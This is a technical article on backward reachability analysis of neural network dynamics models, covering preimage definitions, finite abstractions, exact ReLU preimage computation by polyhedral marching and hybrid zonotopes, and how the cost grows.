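# Backward reachability and preimage computation through neural dynamics models

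## Running a learned dynamics model backward: definitions and difficulties

A dynamics model is a rule that takes the state of a system at one moment and returns its state a short time later. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, and a car's might be its position, heading and speed. Engineers can derive the rule from physics, or they can record many transitions of the real system and train a neural network to predict the next state from the current one. The trained network is called a neural dynamics model. Backward reachability analysis uses such a model to check safety. It starts from states that must never occur, such as collisions, and computes which earlier states lead to them under the model. If the system never starts from one of those earlier states, the model predicts no collision.

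Forward analysis is more common. It starts from the initial states, computes every state the model can reach, and checks that none of them is unsafe. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues write in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that backward analysis has received far less attention, partly because the known techniques scaled poorly. Evaluating a network forward takes a few matrix multiplications, but no comparable procedure runs one backward, and this causes most of the difficulty in backward analysis.

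### States, sets and one small network

The model is x' = f(x, u), where x is the current state (a vector of n numbers), u is the control input, and x' is the next state. Without a control input, it is x' = f(x). The domain D is the bounded set of states, and any inputs, that the analysis covers. The unsafe set U contains the states that must not occur. Most methods take U as a polyhedron, defined by linear inequalities Hx' ≤ h, with one row of the matrix H and one entry of the vector h per inequality. An unsafe region with a curved boundary must first be enclosed in a polyhedron.

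Given a set S of current states, its image is the set of next states:

f(S) = { f(x) : x ∈ S }

The preimage of U goes the other way. It collects the states in the domain that the model sends into U:

f⁻¹(U) = { x ∈ D : f(x) ∈ U }

The notation is slightly misleading, because f⁻¹(U) exists whether or not f has an inverse. Terminology also varies. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) defines a "backward reachable set" by this formula, with D a box, while *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "backprojection set".

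A very small network shows most of what can go wrong. Call it the fold model:

x' = |x| − 1 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, on D = [−2, 2], with U = [0.5, 1]

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so this is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. It folds the line at zero, giving x and −x the same next state. A state lands in U when |x| is between 1.5 and 2, which makes the preimage [−2, −1.5] ∪ [1.5, 2], with one piece at each end of the domain. The smallest interval containing both pieces, their interval hull, is the whole domain, [−2, 2]. A method that describes preimages by one interval (or, in higher dimensions, one box) therefore returns an answer that is correct but useless, because it includes the whole domain when only a quarter of it leads to U. Other convex shapes would not help, because every convex set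 in one dimension is an interval.

### Which predecessors an avoid proof needs

Each state of the fold model has exactly one next state. Add a disturbance, or a control input that nobody has fixed yet, and a state has several possible next states. Let F(x) be the set of them. Akinwande and colleagues separate two kinds of predecessor, which for a one-step move are:

may-predecessors of U: { x ∈ D : F(x) ∩ U ≠ ∅ }, the states from which at least one possible next state lies in U

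must-predecessors of U: { x ∈ D : F(x) ⊆ U }, the states from which every possible next state lies in U

Without uncertainty, the may-predecessors and must-predecessors both equal the ordinary preimage. If the fold model has a disturbance w with |w| ≤ 0.1, so that x' = |x| − 1 + w, then the may-predecessors of U are the states in D with |x| ≥ 1.4, and the must-predecessors are those with 1.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.9.

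To prove that a system avoids U, one needs an outer set of the may-predecessors, meaning a computed set P that certainly contains all of them. The argument takes two lines:

1. If the system is in U at the next step, its current state has a possible next state in U, so the current state is a may-predecessor and lies in P.
2. Hence a system whose current state lies outside P cannot be in U at the next step.

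A safety check needs an outer approximation of the may-predecessor set, one that contains every state from which some disturbance leads to U. The must-predecessor set is too small because it leaves out states that reach U under only some disturbances. In the disturbed fold model, for example, the state 1.45 moves to 0.45 and misses U when w = 0, but moves to 0.55 and hits U when w = 0.1. An inner approximation, which is certain to lie within the true set, can also leave out unsafe states. For the undisturbed model, [1.5, 2] is a valid inner approximation, but treating its complement as safe would wrongly clear the state −1.7, which the model sends to 0.7, inside U.

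Inner sets of must-predecessors, the states guaranteed to lead to a target, are used to prove that a system reaches a goal. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) computed such sets in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. Rober and colleagues turned to outer sets because these inner sets may miss states that reach the target and so cannot certify safety.

The may/must distinction matters even for a network with no disturbance. Most practical methods replace the network with a simpler system that bounds it, such as a lower and an upper linear function. This system has many possible next states where the network has one. Its may-predecessors form an outer approximation of the network's true preimage, and its must-predecessors form an inner approximation. Rober and colleagues define their two approximations this way.

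### Turning the model into a finite graph

Computing a single step backward is rarely enough. To reason about trajectories of any length, one can divide the domain into finitely many cells and build a graph with a node for each cell and an edge from one cell to another whenever the model can move some state in the first into the second. A computer can search this graph, called a finite abstraction, exhaustively. This search is the core of model checking, which either confirms that every run of the graph meets a specification or returns a run that violates it, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains.

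The search is worth something only if the graph is sound. Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), in *$S^3$*, give two conditions:

- The cells together cover the state space, and the cells marked as initial cover all the initial states.
- For every cell C, the image f(C) lies inside the union of the cells to which C has an edge.

Under these conditions every trajectory of the model follows a path through the graph. The first state lies in some initial cell, and if a state lies in a cell C, the next state lies in a cell to which C has an edge. So if no path leads from an initial cell to a cell that touches U, no trajectory enters U. A missing edge can make an avoid proof miss a crash, while an extra edge can only cause a false alarm.

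Superfluous edges, known as spurious transitions, come from loose bounds on the image. For example, the true image of the cell [−0.2, 0.2] under the fold model is [−1, −0.8]. Interval arithmetic, the method of bounding a network that takes the least computation, bounds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately between 0 and 0.2, then adds the extremes as if both units could reach 0.2 together. This gives [−1, −0.6]. If the neighboring cell is [−0.7, −0.2], the graph gains an edge to it that no state of the model follows.

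Peper and colleagues assume known dynamics that are at least twice differentiable. Their definition of soundness carries over to neural dynamics models, but their method of bounding images by Taylor expansion does not carry over to ReLU networks, which have kinks. In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) start from a network x(k+1) = Φ(x(k), u(k)). They use sampled data to divide its working zone into cells, bound the image of each cell with a network verification tool, and add an edge from that cell to every cell the bounded image intersects.

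They then remove some self-loops, which are edges from a cell to itself. With a short sampling time, many states stay in the same cell for a step or two, and the resulting loop makes it look as though the system could stay there for ever. They remove the loop where sampled traces always leave the cell within a set number of steps. Strictly, this breaks the second condition, because some states do follow the edge. A proof that the system never enters U remains valid, because removing a self-loop doesn't change which cells are downstream of which. But a proof that the system eventually leaves a cell is no longer valid, because it now relies on the samples.

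### Why the network has no inverse to run

The fold model is small enough to invert by hand, one layer at a time. Its output layer computes z₁ + z₂ − 1, where z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x), so the next state lies in U when 1.5 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. This condition describes an infinitely long diagonal strip in the (z₁, z₂) plane, because a sum does not determine its two terms. The hidden layer can't produce most of the strip, because ReLU outputs are never negative and x and −x are never both positive, so at least one of z₁ and z₂ is always zero. Only two short segments remain. On the segment where z₂ = 0 and z₁ runs from 1.5 to 2, the condition z₂ = 0 alone allows any x ≥ 0, and the value of z₁ narrows this to [1.5, 2]. The other segment gives [−2, −1.5].

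Rober and colleagues identify two obstacles to running a network backward. A ReLU output of zero corresponds to every input x ≤ 0, so inverting the unit can give an infinitely large set. Weight matrices may also be singular or rank-deficient, so that whole lines or planes of inputs share one output. Everett and colleagues add that the matrices need not be square. A dynamics model with n states and m control inputs takes n + m numbers and returns n, so it cannot be one-to-one, however well it is trained.

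The third obstacle is that separate regions can map to the same set, as the two ends of the fold do. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes each hidden layer as folding the space that the previous layer produced. For example, taking the absolute value of each coordinate in the plane lays all four quadrants on top of one another, so anything a later layer computes on the folded plane appears in each quadrant. The building block is the same pair of units as in the fold model, and *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) contains a two-layer network made of such pairs that divides its input plane into 16 regions. Every further fold can multiply the number of pieces in a preimage. These constructions use hand-picked weights, so they show that a network can fold space many times, but not whether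 trained dynamics models do.

The evidence on whether learned dynamics models are invertible is mixed. Under a smooth differential equation, each state has only one past. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, point out that a discrete time step fitted to such an equation can lose this property, and that textbook numerical integrators lose it too. They studied the Brusselator, a two-variable model of an oscillating chemical reaction. After a standard Euler discretisation, every point on its cycle had three preimages, one on the cycle and two elsewhere. A ReLU network trained on the same system also had extra preimages. But their network for the Van der Pol oscillator, another standard test system, was invertible on a square slightly larger than the region from which they drew its training data. Vincent and Schwager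 (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, found invertible ReLU networks "surprisingly common in practice". Their examples also included a learned Van der Pol model, for which invertibility made their backward computation 16 times faster.

An analyst therefore has to check whether the model is invertible. Cui and colleagues' test maximises the distance between x and y over a bounded region, subject to f(x) = f(y). The model is invertible on that region exactly when the maximum is zero. For the fold model on [−2, 2], the maximum is 4, reached at x = −2 and y = 2.

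A general method must also handle models that fail the test, and exact computation is hard in general. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) cites the result that finding a network's exact preimage is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Exact methods for ReLU networks work through activation patterns, each of which records which units are on.

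### Why the domain has to be bounded

The definition of the preimage includes the domain D because a preimage computed without it can contain unrealistic states. For example, the one-unit model x' = ReLU(x) with U = [0, 0.5] has the preimage (-∞, 0.5] over the whole real line, and most of that set has no physical meaning. Rober and colleagues give the example of a vehicle. If its speed can be arbitrarily high, the positions from which it could hit an obstacle within the time horizon spread very far, although the practitioner may know that it never travels so fast. The target set does not specify which earlier states are realistic, so the analyst has to supply that information through D.

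Another reason to restrict the domain is that a learned model can be trusted only near its training data, so Yang and colleagues take their working zone from the samples. A small domain also removes some of the spurious past states that Cui and colleagues describe. In one of their examples, the true system is dx/dt = x² + bx + c. An Euler step of length τ gives x' = x + τ(x² + bx + c), which is quadratic in x for a known x'. With b = c = 0 and x' = 0, the solutions are the true past state x = 0 and an artefact at x = −1/τ. If the domain is [−2, 2], a step of 0.1 puts the artefact outside it, at −10, but a step of 0.5 puts it at −2, which the domain includes.

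Finally, the bounding methods work only over a given region. No straight line stays above ReLU(x) for every real x, because a line with positive slope is negative far enough to the left, and ReLU eventually rises above any line with zero or negative slope. Over [−2, 2], the line (x + 2)/2 is an upper bound.

The conclusion now covers only trajectories that remain in D. This restriction excludes nothing in the fold model, since the image of [−2, 2] is [−1, 1] and no trajectory can leave. For other models, one must either prove the same containment or treat everything outside D as unsafe. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) includes containment in the specification, which requires a trajectory to reach its goal while staying within a compact domain. Akinwande and colleagues instead assume that the operating domain contains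 every state they expect the system to visit, which is reasonable for many machines.

### Where the network sits

Much of the published work on backward reachability does not use a neural dynamics model. The network can be in one of three places, and the constraint Hx' ≤ h enters differently in each.

When the network f gives the next state directly, x' = f(x, u), that state lies in U exactly when H f(x, u) ≤ h. This constrains the network's output to a polyhedron that is the same for every state. Yang and colleagues work in this setting, as do Vincent and Schwager with their learned oscillator and pendulum models.

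When the network is the controller, the dynamics are known and the network chooses the control input, u = π(x). This arrangement is a neural feedback loop, and Rober and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both study it. If the known dynamics are linear, x' = Ax + Bπ(x) + c, the condition becomes

HBπ(x) ≤ h − Hc − HAx

Because the state now appears on the right-hand side as well, the dangerous control values depend on where the system is, and one cannot fix a bad set of controls and compute its preimage under π alone. One remedy is to treat the whole loop as a single function. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) does this, so its f⁻¹ returns the states from which the policy drives the system into the unsafe region at the next step. For linear dynamics and a ReLU controller, the loop is a single ReLU network, since the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) lets a pair of extra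 units carry each state variable through every hidden layer. For nonlinear dynamics it is not, so Rober and colleagues enclose the known physics between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds, and this approximation of the physics loosens the result.

When the network is a residual, it learns only what a physical model p leaves out: x' = p(x, u) + r(x, u). The condition for landing in U is

H r(x, u) ≤ h − H p(x, u)

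and again the limit on the network's output moves with the state. The fold model has a form like this. Take x − 1 as the known physics and r(x) = 2 ReLU(−x) as the learned correction. The sum is still |x| − 1, and a state lands in U when r(x) lies between 1.5 − x and 2 − x, which yields the same two pieces as before from one hidden unit where the full model needed two.

The calculation would be the same if r were a controller, rather than a residual, in a system with x' = x − 1 + u. Akinwande and colleagues analyse systems whose next state is x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)δ, where F is known, u is a network, ε is a disturbance and δ is a time step. This has the same algebraic form as a residual model, but their network is a controller, so their experiments are evidence about controllers.

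A proof about a controller network covers the same network that runs on the machine, so any doubt is about the physics around it. A neural dynamics model, or a learned residual, stands in for the physics, so a proof that it avoids U applies to the real system only once someone has bounded the difference between the model and that system.

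## Exact preimages of ReLU dynamics models

The fold model was easy to invert by hand because it is a straight line on each side of zero. Similarly, every ReLU network divides its input space into polyhedra and computes a single affine function, meaning a matrix times the input plus a constant, on each one. Computing the preimage of a polyhedral target under one affine function takes little more than a matrix multiplication. Computing the full preimage is slow when there are many pieces, and exact methods differ mainly in how they find and store them.

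### One affine function per activation pattern

Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU to every entry:

s_i = W_i z_{i−1} + b_i,  z_i = ReLU(s_i),  with z_0 = x

The output layer L has no ReLU, so y = W_L z_{L−1} + b_L. A hidden unit's pre-activation is its value before the ReLU, which is an entry of s_i. The activation pattern has a 1 for each hidden unit with a positive pre-activation and a 0 for the rest.

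Fix the pattern, and each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. Let Λ_i be the diagonal matrix that holds layer i's ones and zeros. Then z_i = Λ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), which is affine, and substituting each layer into the next gives

y = C_k x + d_k,  where C_k = W_L Λ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Λ_1 W_1

Here k indexes the patterns and d_k is the constant term that results from the biases. Stopping the same substitution at an earlier layer gives each hidden unit's pre-activation as an affine function of x. Pattern k fixes the sign of each pre-activation, which confines x to one side of a hyperplane. A network with N hidden units therefore gives N half-spaces, whose intersection is the polyhedron P_k on which pattern k holds. On a face of P_k, some unit's pre-activation is zero. That unit outputs zero whether it is treated as on or off, so P_k can include its boundary, and adjacent pieces agree where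 they meet.

The half-space of a unit in a later layer depends on which earlier units are on. Two steps of the fold model show this. They give x'' = ||x| − 1| − 1, a network with two hidden layers of two units each. Both units in the second layer switch where |x| = 1, which is the point x = 1 when the first layer's pattern is 1 0 and the point x = −1 when it is 0 1. The pieces are:

| Piece | Pattern (layer 1, layer 2) | x'' |
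|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | 0 1, 1 0 | −x − 2 |
| [−1, 0] | 0 1, 0 1 | x |
| [0, 1] | 1 0, 0 1 | −x |
| [1, 2] | 1 0, 1 0 | x − 2 |

Four units allow 16 patterns, but only these four hold on an interval. Others hold at a single point, such as x = 0, and aren't needed to describe the function. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026), which covers networks without biases, omits such patterns. It also shows that different full-dimensional pieces always have different patterns, since some unit must be positive inside one and negative inside the other. A pattern therefore identifies its piece.

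Now take a polyhedral target {y : Ay ≤ b}, for instance an unsafe set. On piece k the output is C_k x + d_k, so the condition becomes A(C_k x + d_k) ≤ b, or

A C_k x ≤ b − A d_k

The affine formula describes the network only on P_k, so piece k contributes {x : A C_k x ≤ b − A d_k} ∩ P_k. The preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all the pieces in the domain. The derivation never inverts C_k, so C_k can be singular. Computing the image of a piece is harder because, when C_k is singular, finding the image's half-spaces requires eliminating variables.

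For the fold model and U = [0.5, 1], the piece [0, 2] has C = 1 and d = −1, so the condition gives 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2. The other piece gives [−2, −1.5] in the same way. For two steps of the model, all four intersections are empty. On [1, 2], for example, x − 2 ≥ 0.5 would need x ≥ 2.5. Since the four pieces cover the domain, this proves that no state in the domain is in U two steps later.

### Marching from piece to piece

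Trying all 2^N activation patterns is infeasible for any useful network. Vincent and Schwager avoid this with Reachable Polyhedral Marching, which starts on one piece and steps across its faces to neighboring pieces until it has covered the domain. Earlier exact methods push sets through the network one layer at a time and produce nothing usable until the last layer.

The march begins at any state in the interior of a piece. Evaluating the network there gives the activation pattern, and the formulas above give the half-spaces, C_k and d_k. Many of the N half-spaces are duplicates or have no effect. In the two-step fold, for example, the half-spaces for the piece [1, 2] include x ≥ 0 twice and x ≥ 1 twice, and x ≥ 1 makes x ≥ 0 redundant.

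To find the essential constraints, the algorithm first deletes duplicates. Then, for each remaining constraint a·x ≤ c, it solves a linear program that maximizes a·x subject to all the other constraints. If the maximum is at most c, the others already imply the constraint and the algorithm drops it. For example, to test x ≥ 0 when x ≥ 1 is also a constraint, it maximizes −x subject to x ≥ 1. The maximum is −1, which is less than 0, so it drops x ≥ 0. This takes up to one linear program per unit, although a quick bounding-box test can remove as many as 90% of the redundant constraints beforehand. Each surviving constraint defines a face with a neighboring piece on the other side, unless the face is on the boundary of the domain.

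The neighbor's pattern follows from the current one without any search, because pre-activations are continuous. A unit whose pre-activation is non-zero on the shared face keeps its sign a short way beyond it, so its digit stays the same. Only two groups of units can change:

- units whose own hyperplane contains the shared face
- units whose pre-activation is zero everywhere on the current piece, which can happen when every unit feeding them is off

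A flip in one layer can change what a later unit receives, so the algorithm goes through both groups layer by layer instead of flipping only the units that define the face. It recomputes each unit's half-space from the digits it has already updated, then sets the unit's digit so that the half-space faces away from the old piece. In the two-step fold, crossing x = 0 from [0, 1] flips both first-layer units. The second-layer units have pre-activations of −1 and 1 there, so they keep their digits, even though their boundary moves from x = 1 to x = −1.

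The algorithm adds each activation pattern it finds to a queue, skipping duplicates. All the pieces connect through shared faces, so the algorithm has visited every piece by the time the queue is empty. Computing a preimage adds one operation per piece, the intersection derived above, and a single run can compute preimages for several targets. Memory use is modest because finished pieces can be written to disk, leaving only an N-bit activation pattern for each in memory.

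The march can stop at the first non-empty intersection if that settles the question. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units that advise drones on avoiding collisions. These networks output advisories rather than next states, so the test measures only search speed. They checked that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two networks violated this property, and the march found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds for each, while the fastest exact layer-by-layer method took 6.66 and 5.45 seconds. Two other networks satisfied it, but proving that took 19.72 and 31.92 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method. Proving avoidance is always the slow case because the march must finish, since an unfinished march has found only a subset of the preimage.

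The computed preimages are exact only up to rounding error, because the linear programs run in floating-point arithmetic. The redundancy test also fails unless the algorithm first removes constraints that are duplicates up to rounding. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines the same pieces in a form suited to certificates in rational numbers, which have no rounding error.

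### Invertible models and connected preimages

The march spends most of its time on pieces that don't meet the preimage. It can skip most of them if the model is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map onto its output space with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set under such a map is connected. So once the march has found one piece that meets the preimage, it can find the rest by stepping only from pieces that meet it to their neighbors.

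Vincent and Schwager use a 1975 theorem on piecewise-affine functions to test whether the model is a homeomorphism. If the model has n state variables and no free control input, every C_k is an n × n matrix. The model is a homeomorphism if, for each r from 1 to n, the determinant of the top-left r × r block of C_k is non-zero and has the same sign on every piece. The fold model fails this test because C = 1 on one side and C = −1 on the other. In higher dimensions, the condition for r = n rules out models where a piece maps space to a lower dimension, or where some pieces reverse orientation and others preserve it.

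Passing the test is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. A model that rotates the plane by a quarter turn is invertible, but it fails the test because the top-left entry of its matrix is zero.

The test requires C_k for every piece, so the march must visit them all. The test is still useful over several time steps, because a composition of homeomorphisms is a homeomorphism. One can test the one-step model, which has relatively few pieces, and then restrict the search in the much larger network made by concatenating copies of it.

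Vincent and Schwager did this for a learned van der Pol oscillator. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to predict the state 0.1 seconds ahead, with time reversed. In reversed time, states inside the oscillator's loop move toward the origin instead of out to the loop. They wanted to find this region of attraction, the set of states that converge to the stable point. The network has 248 pieces. A fixed point on piece k solves C_k x + d_k = x and lies inside P_k, and it is stable if every eigenvalue of C_k has magnitude below one. Vincent and Schwager enclosed the stable point in a small polyhedron of states guaranteed to converge to it, then computed that polyhedron's preimages.

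For ten steps, the concatenated network has 33,946 pieces. The restricted march explored only 2,735 of them and took one minute on a 2013 laptop, while the full march took 16 minutes. As the number of steps increased to 30, the computed region came closer to the true oscillator's.

An unsafe set calls for more care than a region of attraction. The march for a region of attraction can start from the fixed point, since the model maps it to itself, but for an unsafe set one must first find a state that the model sends into the set. A connected preimage can also leave the bounded domain and come back in, which splits the part inside the domain into separate pieces. A march confined to the domain would find only one of them. Missing the others is harmless for a region of attraction but would invalidate a proof that the system avoids the unsafe set, so for an unsafe set the march must be free to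 follow the preimage outside the domain.

### A pendulum and a taxiing aircraft

Vincent and Schwager (2021) trained a network with a single layer of 12 units to predict the motion of a damped pendulum over 0.1 seconds. They concatenated 50 copies to predict 50 steps, which gave a network with 600 hidden units. For angles within 90° of rest and speeds up to 90° per second, the combined network has 2,781 pieces, and marching through them and computing their images took 87 seconds. They found that only initial states with positive angles end up within 5° and 2° per second of the origin after 50 steps. A real pendulum is symmetric, so the exact preimage exposed an error in the learned model that a few simulated trajectories could easily have missed.

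A later pendulum model adds a motor, and its network takes the torque as a third input. The network has only 217 pieces over the full range of angles, with torques up to 5 newton-metres. Vincent and Schwager used it to compute a control invariant set, which contains the states from which some choice of torque can keep the pendulum inside the allowed range forever, without passing through the bottom position. They gave the pieces to an existing toolbox, which starts with the whole range and repeatedly discards every state that no torque can keep in the remaining set. The computation converged after 61 iterations and 10 hours. The resulting set has three separate regions, built from 958 polyhedra. In the middle region, the motor can hold the pendulum up. In the outer two, the motor is too weak to swing the pendulum back to the top but can keep it from reaching the bottom. Because the network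 has so few pieces, most of the 10 hours must have been taken up by the repeated set operations.

The largest example joins three networks to model a small aircraft that taxies along a runway, steering by a wing camera. The first network simulates the camera image for each position and heading, the second turns the image into a rudder angle, and the third predicts the state 0.2 seconds later. Together they form one ReLU network that maps the current state to the next, so this neural dynamics model includes the controller. Within 5 metres of the centerline and 15° of the runway's heading, the combined network has 93,298 pieces, which took 44 hours to find on a desktop machine. Vincent and Schwager estimate that earlier methods for computing regions of attraction handled around a thousand pieces.

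The combined network passed the homeomorphism test and has two stable fixed points and one unstable one. The stable points' regions of attraction, computed 51 steps back, consist of 13,805 polyhedra. To compute these regions, the researchers went back one step at a time, followed only connected preimages, and merged polyhedra after every step. The guarantee covers the three networks but not the real camera and aircraft.

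### Cutting the graph of the network

A different exact method works with the graph of the model, the set of all pairs of a state and its successor:

G = {(x, y) : x ∈ D, y = f(x)}

The preimage of U is the projection onto x of the pairs (x, y) in the graph G with y in U. G does not depend on U, so it can be computed once and reused for every unsafe set and every backward step. However, G bends at every face between its pieces, which makes it hard to store in a form that is easy to restrict to y in U and project onto x.

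Zonotopes provide one. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ, where c is a center, G is now a matrix whose columns are called generators, and each entry of ξ ranges from −1 to 1. It is a cube after an affine map. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations Eξ = e, which slice the cube before the map, and can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. A hybrid zonotope adds a vector β whose entries are either −1 or 1:

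{c + Gξ + Bβ : |ξ_i| ≤ 1, β_j ∈ {−1, 1}, Eξ + Fβ = e}

Fixing the binary variables β gives a constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with n_b binaries is a union of 2^(n_b) constrained zonotopes, many of which may be empty.

One binary is enough for one ReLU. Let s be its input, between −α and α, and z its output. Then

z = (α/2)(1 − ξ₂),  s = z − (α/2)(ξ₁ + β)

subject to ξ₁ + ξ₃ + β = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − β = 1. If β = 1, the second equation forces ξ₂ = ξ₄ = 1, since neither can exceed 1. Then z = 0, while s runs from −α to 0 as ξ₁ varies, and the unit is off. If β = −1, the first equation forces ξ₁ = 1, so s = z, and both run from 0 to α. The unit is on. A third equation ties s to the previous layer's outputs. A network with N hidden units therefore adds 4N continuous variables, N binaries and 3N equations to those that describe the domain.

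Cutting and projecting are now simple. If U is a zonotope with points c_U + G_U η, cutting adds n equations that set the network's output equal to such a point. Projecting onto x drops the rows of c, G and B that describe y.

In residual form, the fold model is x − 1 + r(x), where the learned term is r(x) = 2 ReLU(−x). Over the domain, the graph of r has two straight pieces, x = 1 + ξ with r = 0 and x = −1 + ξ with r = 2 − 2ξ, where ξ is in [−1, 1]. The unsafe set is 0.75 + 0.25η, with η also in [−1, 1]. Setting x − 1 + r equal to this gives ξ = 0.75 + 0.25η on the first piece, so ξ runs from 0.5 to 1 and x from 1.5 to 2. On the second piece it gives −ξ = 0.75 + 0.25η, so x runs from −2 to −1.5. Constrained zonotopes store the two pieces separately, while a hybrid zonotope represents both in one object and uses a binary variable to choose between them.

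### Results from Xu's group

Xiangru Xu's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has developed most of this method, nearly always for networks that act as controllers. The group first represented a ReLU network as a hybrid zonotope in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) and used it for forward analysis, but the representation grew exponentially with the number of units. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), by a separate group, gives an exact representation using a different construction.

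*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) reduces the growth to the linear count above and computes preimages. It considers the system x' = A_d x + B_d π(x), with known matrices and a ReLU controller π. The theorem also applies to neural dynamics models. If A_d = 0 and B_d is the identity, π is a neural dynamics model without control inputs. If A_d comes from physics and B_d is the identity, π is a learned residual. The experiments cover neither case.

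In the first experiment, a controller with 15 hidden units drives a double integrator, a point mass on a line with position and velocity as its state. Computing exact preimages of an unsafe box for five steps took 0.045 seconds. Two outer-bounding algorithms by Rober and colleagues took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds, and their boxes overlapped the initial set. This was a false alarm, since the exact preimages do not touch that set.

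The short computing time is a little misleading because building a hybrid zonotope only involves stacking matrices. The hard part is checking whether it intersects the initial set, which the method leaves to a solver that handles mixed-integer linear programs well. These are linear programs in which some variables can take only two values. The solver took 0.64 seconds for all five steps, about 14 times as long as building the sets. For a four-dimensional ground robot, building the sets took 0.012 seconds and solving the programs took 0.745 seconds. Letting each binary variable take any value between −1 and 1 turns the check into an ordinary linear program, but replaces the exact set with a convex set that contains it.

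Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot represent curved dynamics or smooth activation functions exactly. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) encloses each curve between straight segments, which gives outer approximations of the preimages. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope in place of the flat part, is piecewise linear, so it can be represented exactly. The test system was a Duffing oscillator, a spring with a cubic force, under a learned controller. The outer approximations contained every sampled state of the true preimages, and enclosing the cubic term again over a smaller region tightened them greatly.

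A single hybrid zonotope is much larger than it needs to be, since most settings of its binary variables correspond to no real activation pattern. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, a 2025 letter by Zhang, Winn and colleagues, stores the graph as a union of constrained zonotopes instead. At each layer of the network, the algorithm takes the patterns that the units' ranges allow, combines each one with every piece from the previous layers, and deletes the combinations that a linear program shows to be empty. One constrained zonotope remains for each pattern that occurs in the domain, so these are the same pieces that marching would find, in another notation.

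The letter's model is x' = f(x) + B_π π(x) + Bu, and the letter explicitly allows π to be a model residual as well as a controller. The input u can take any value in an allowed set. If f is linear, the union of constrained zonotopes is exact. Accounting for every possible effect of u enlarges the target before the cut, so the result contains every state from which some allowed input reaches the target. For an unsafe target, these states are the may-predecessors.

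If f is curved, an enclosure with n_f pieces gives an outer set, and each polyhedron in the target produces up to n_π × n_f new ones, where n_π is the number of patterns. For inner sets, the letter replaces f with a linear approximation and shrinks the target by the largest possible error. It also suggests keeping only a well-spread sample of the polyhedra when there are too many. This is sound for an inner set, which stays inside the true set, but not for an outer set, which may no longer contain it.

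The letter reports one experiment, on a car with steering and constant speed, in which π is a nominal controller with ten hidden units. Every start sampled from the inner set three steps back reached the goal, and for one further start the method found a ten-step control sequence. None of the group's backward experiments has used a residual model yet, so only the theorem supports the case closest to neural dynamics models.

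### How the cost grows

The number of pieces depends on the number of hidden units N and the number of inputs n. Vincent and Schwager cite the empirical finding that it is closer to N^n than to 2^N. Three of their learned models, each with two inputs, stayed well below even that:

| Learned model | Hidden units | N^n | Pieces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, 1 step | 40 | 1,600 | 248 |
| Van der Pol, 10 steps | 400 | 160,000 | 33,946 |
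| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | 600 | 360,000 | 2,781 |

The main worry is the exponent n, which grows with every control input. With 40 hidden units, N^n is 1,600 for two inputs, about 2.6 million for four and about 4 billion for six. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, but the property confined the search to a small part of their input space, which is probably why it finished in half a minute. None of the learned dynamics models here has more than two state variables. The amount of computation also can't be estimated in advance, because nobody has a reliable way to predict the number of pieces without enumerating them, and a few hundred units can already produce 100,000 to a million pieces.

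The computation per piece also grows with the size of the network, since each unit adds a constraint and may require solving a linear program. The taxiing model took about 1.7 seconds per piece on a desktop, while the restricted ten-step oscillator search took about 0.02 seconds per piece on an old laptop.

More time steps mean more units. If the number of pieces grew as N^n, ten copies of a model with two inputs would have 100 times as many pieces as one. The oscillator had 137 times as many. The pendulum's count grew much less, perhaps because its states shrink toward rest, so later copies of the network receive inputs from a small region where few units change sign.

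The size of a hybrid zonotope is proportional to the number of units times the number of steps, so storage is rarely the obstacle, but solving the mixed-integer program can take time exponential in the number of binary variables. Five steps of the ground robot needed 95 binary variables. A network of 40 units over 50 steps would need 2,000, far more than in any of these experiments. With separate constrained zonotopes, each check is an easy linear program, but the number of polyhedra can multiply at every step.

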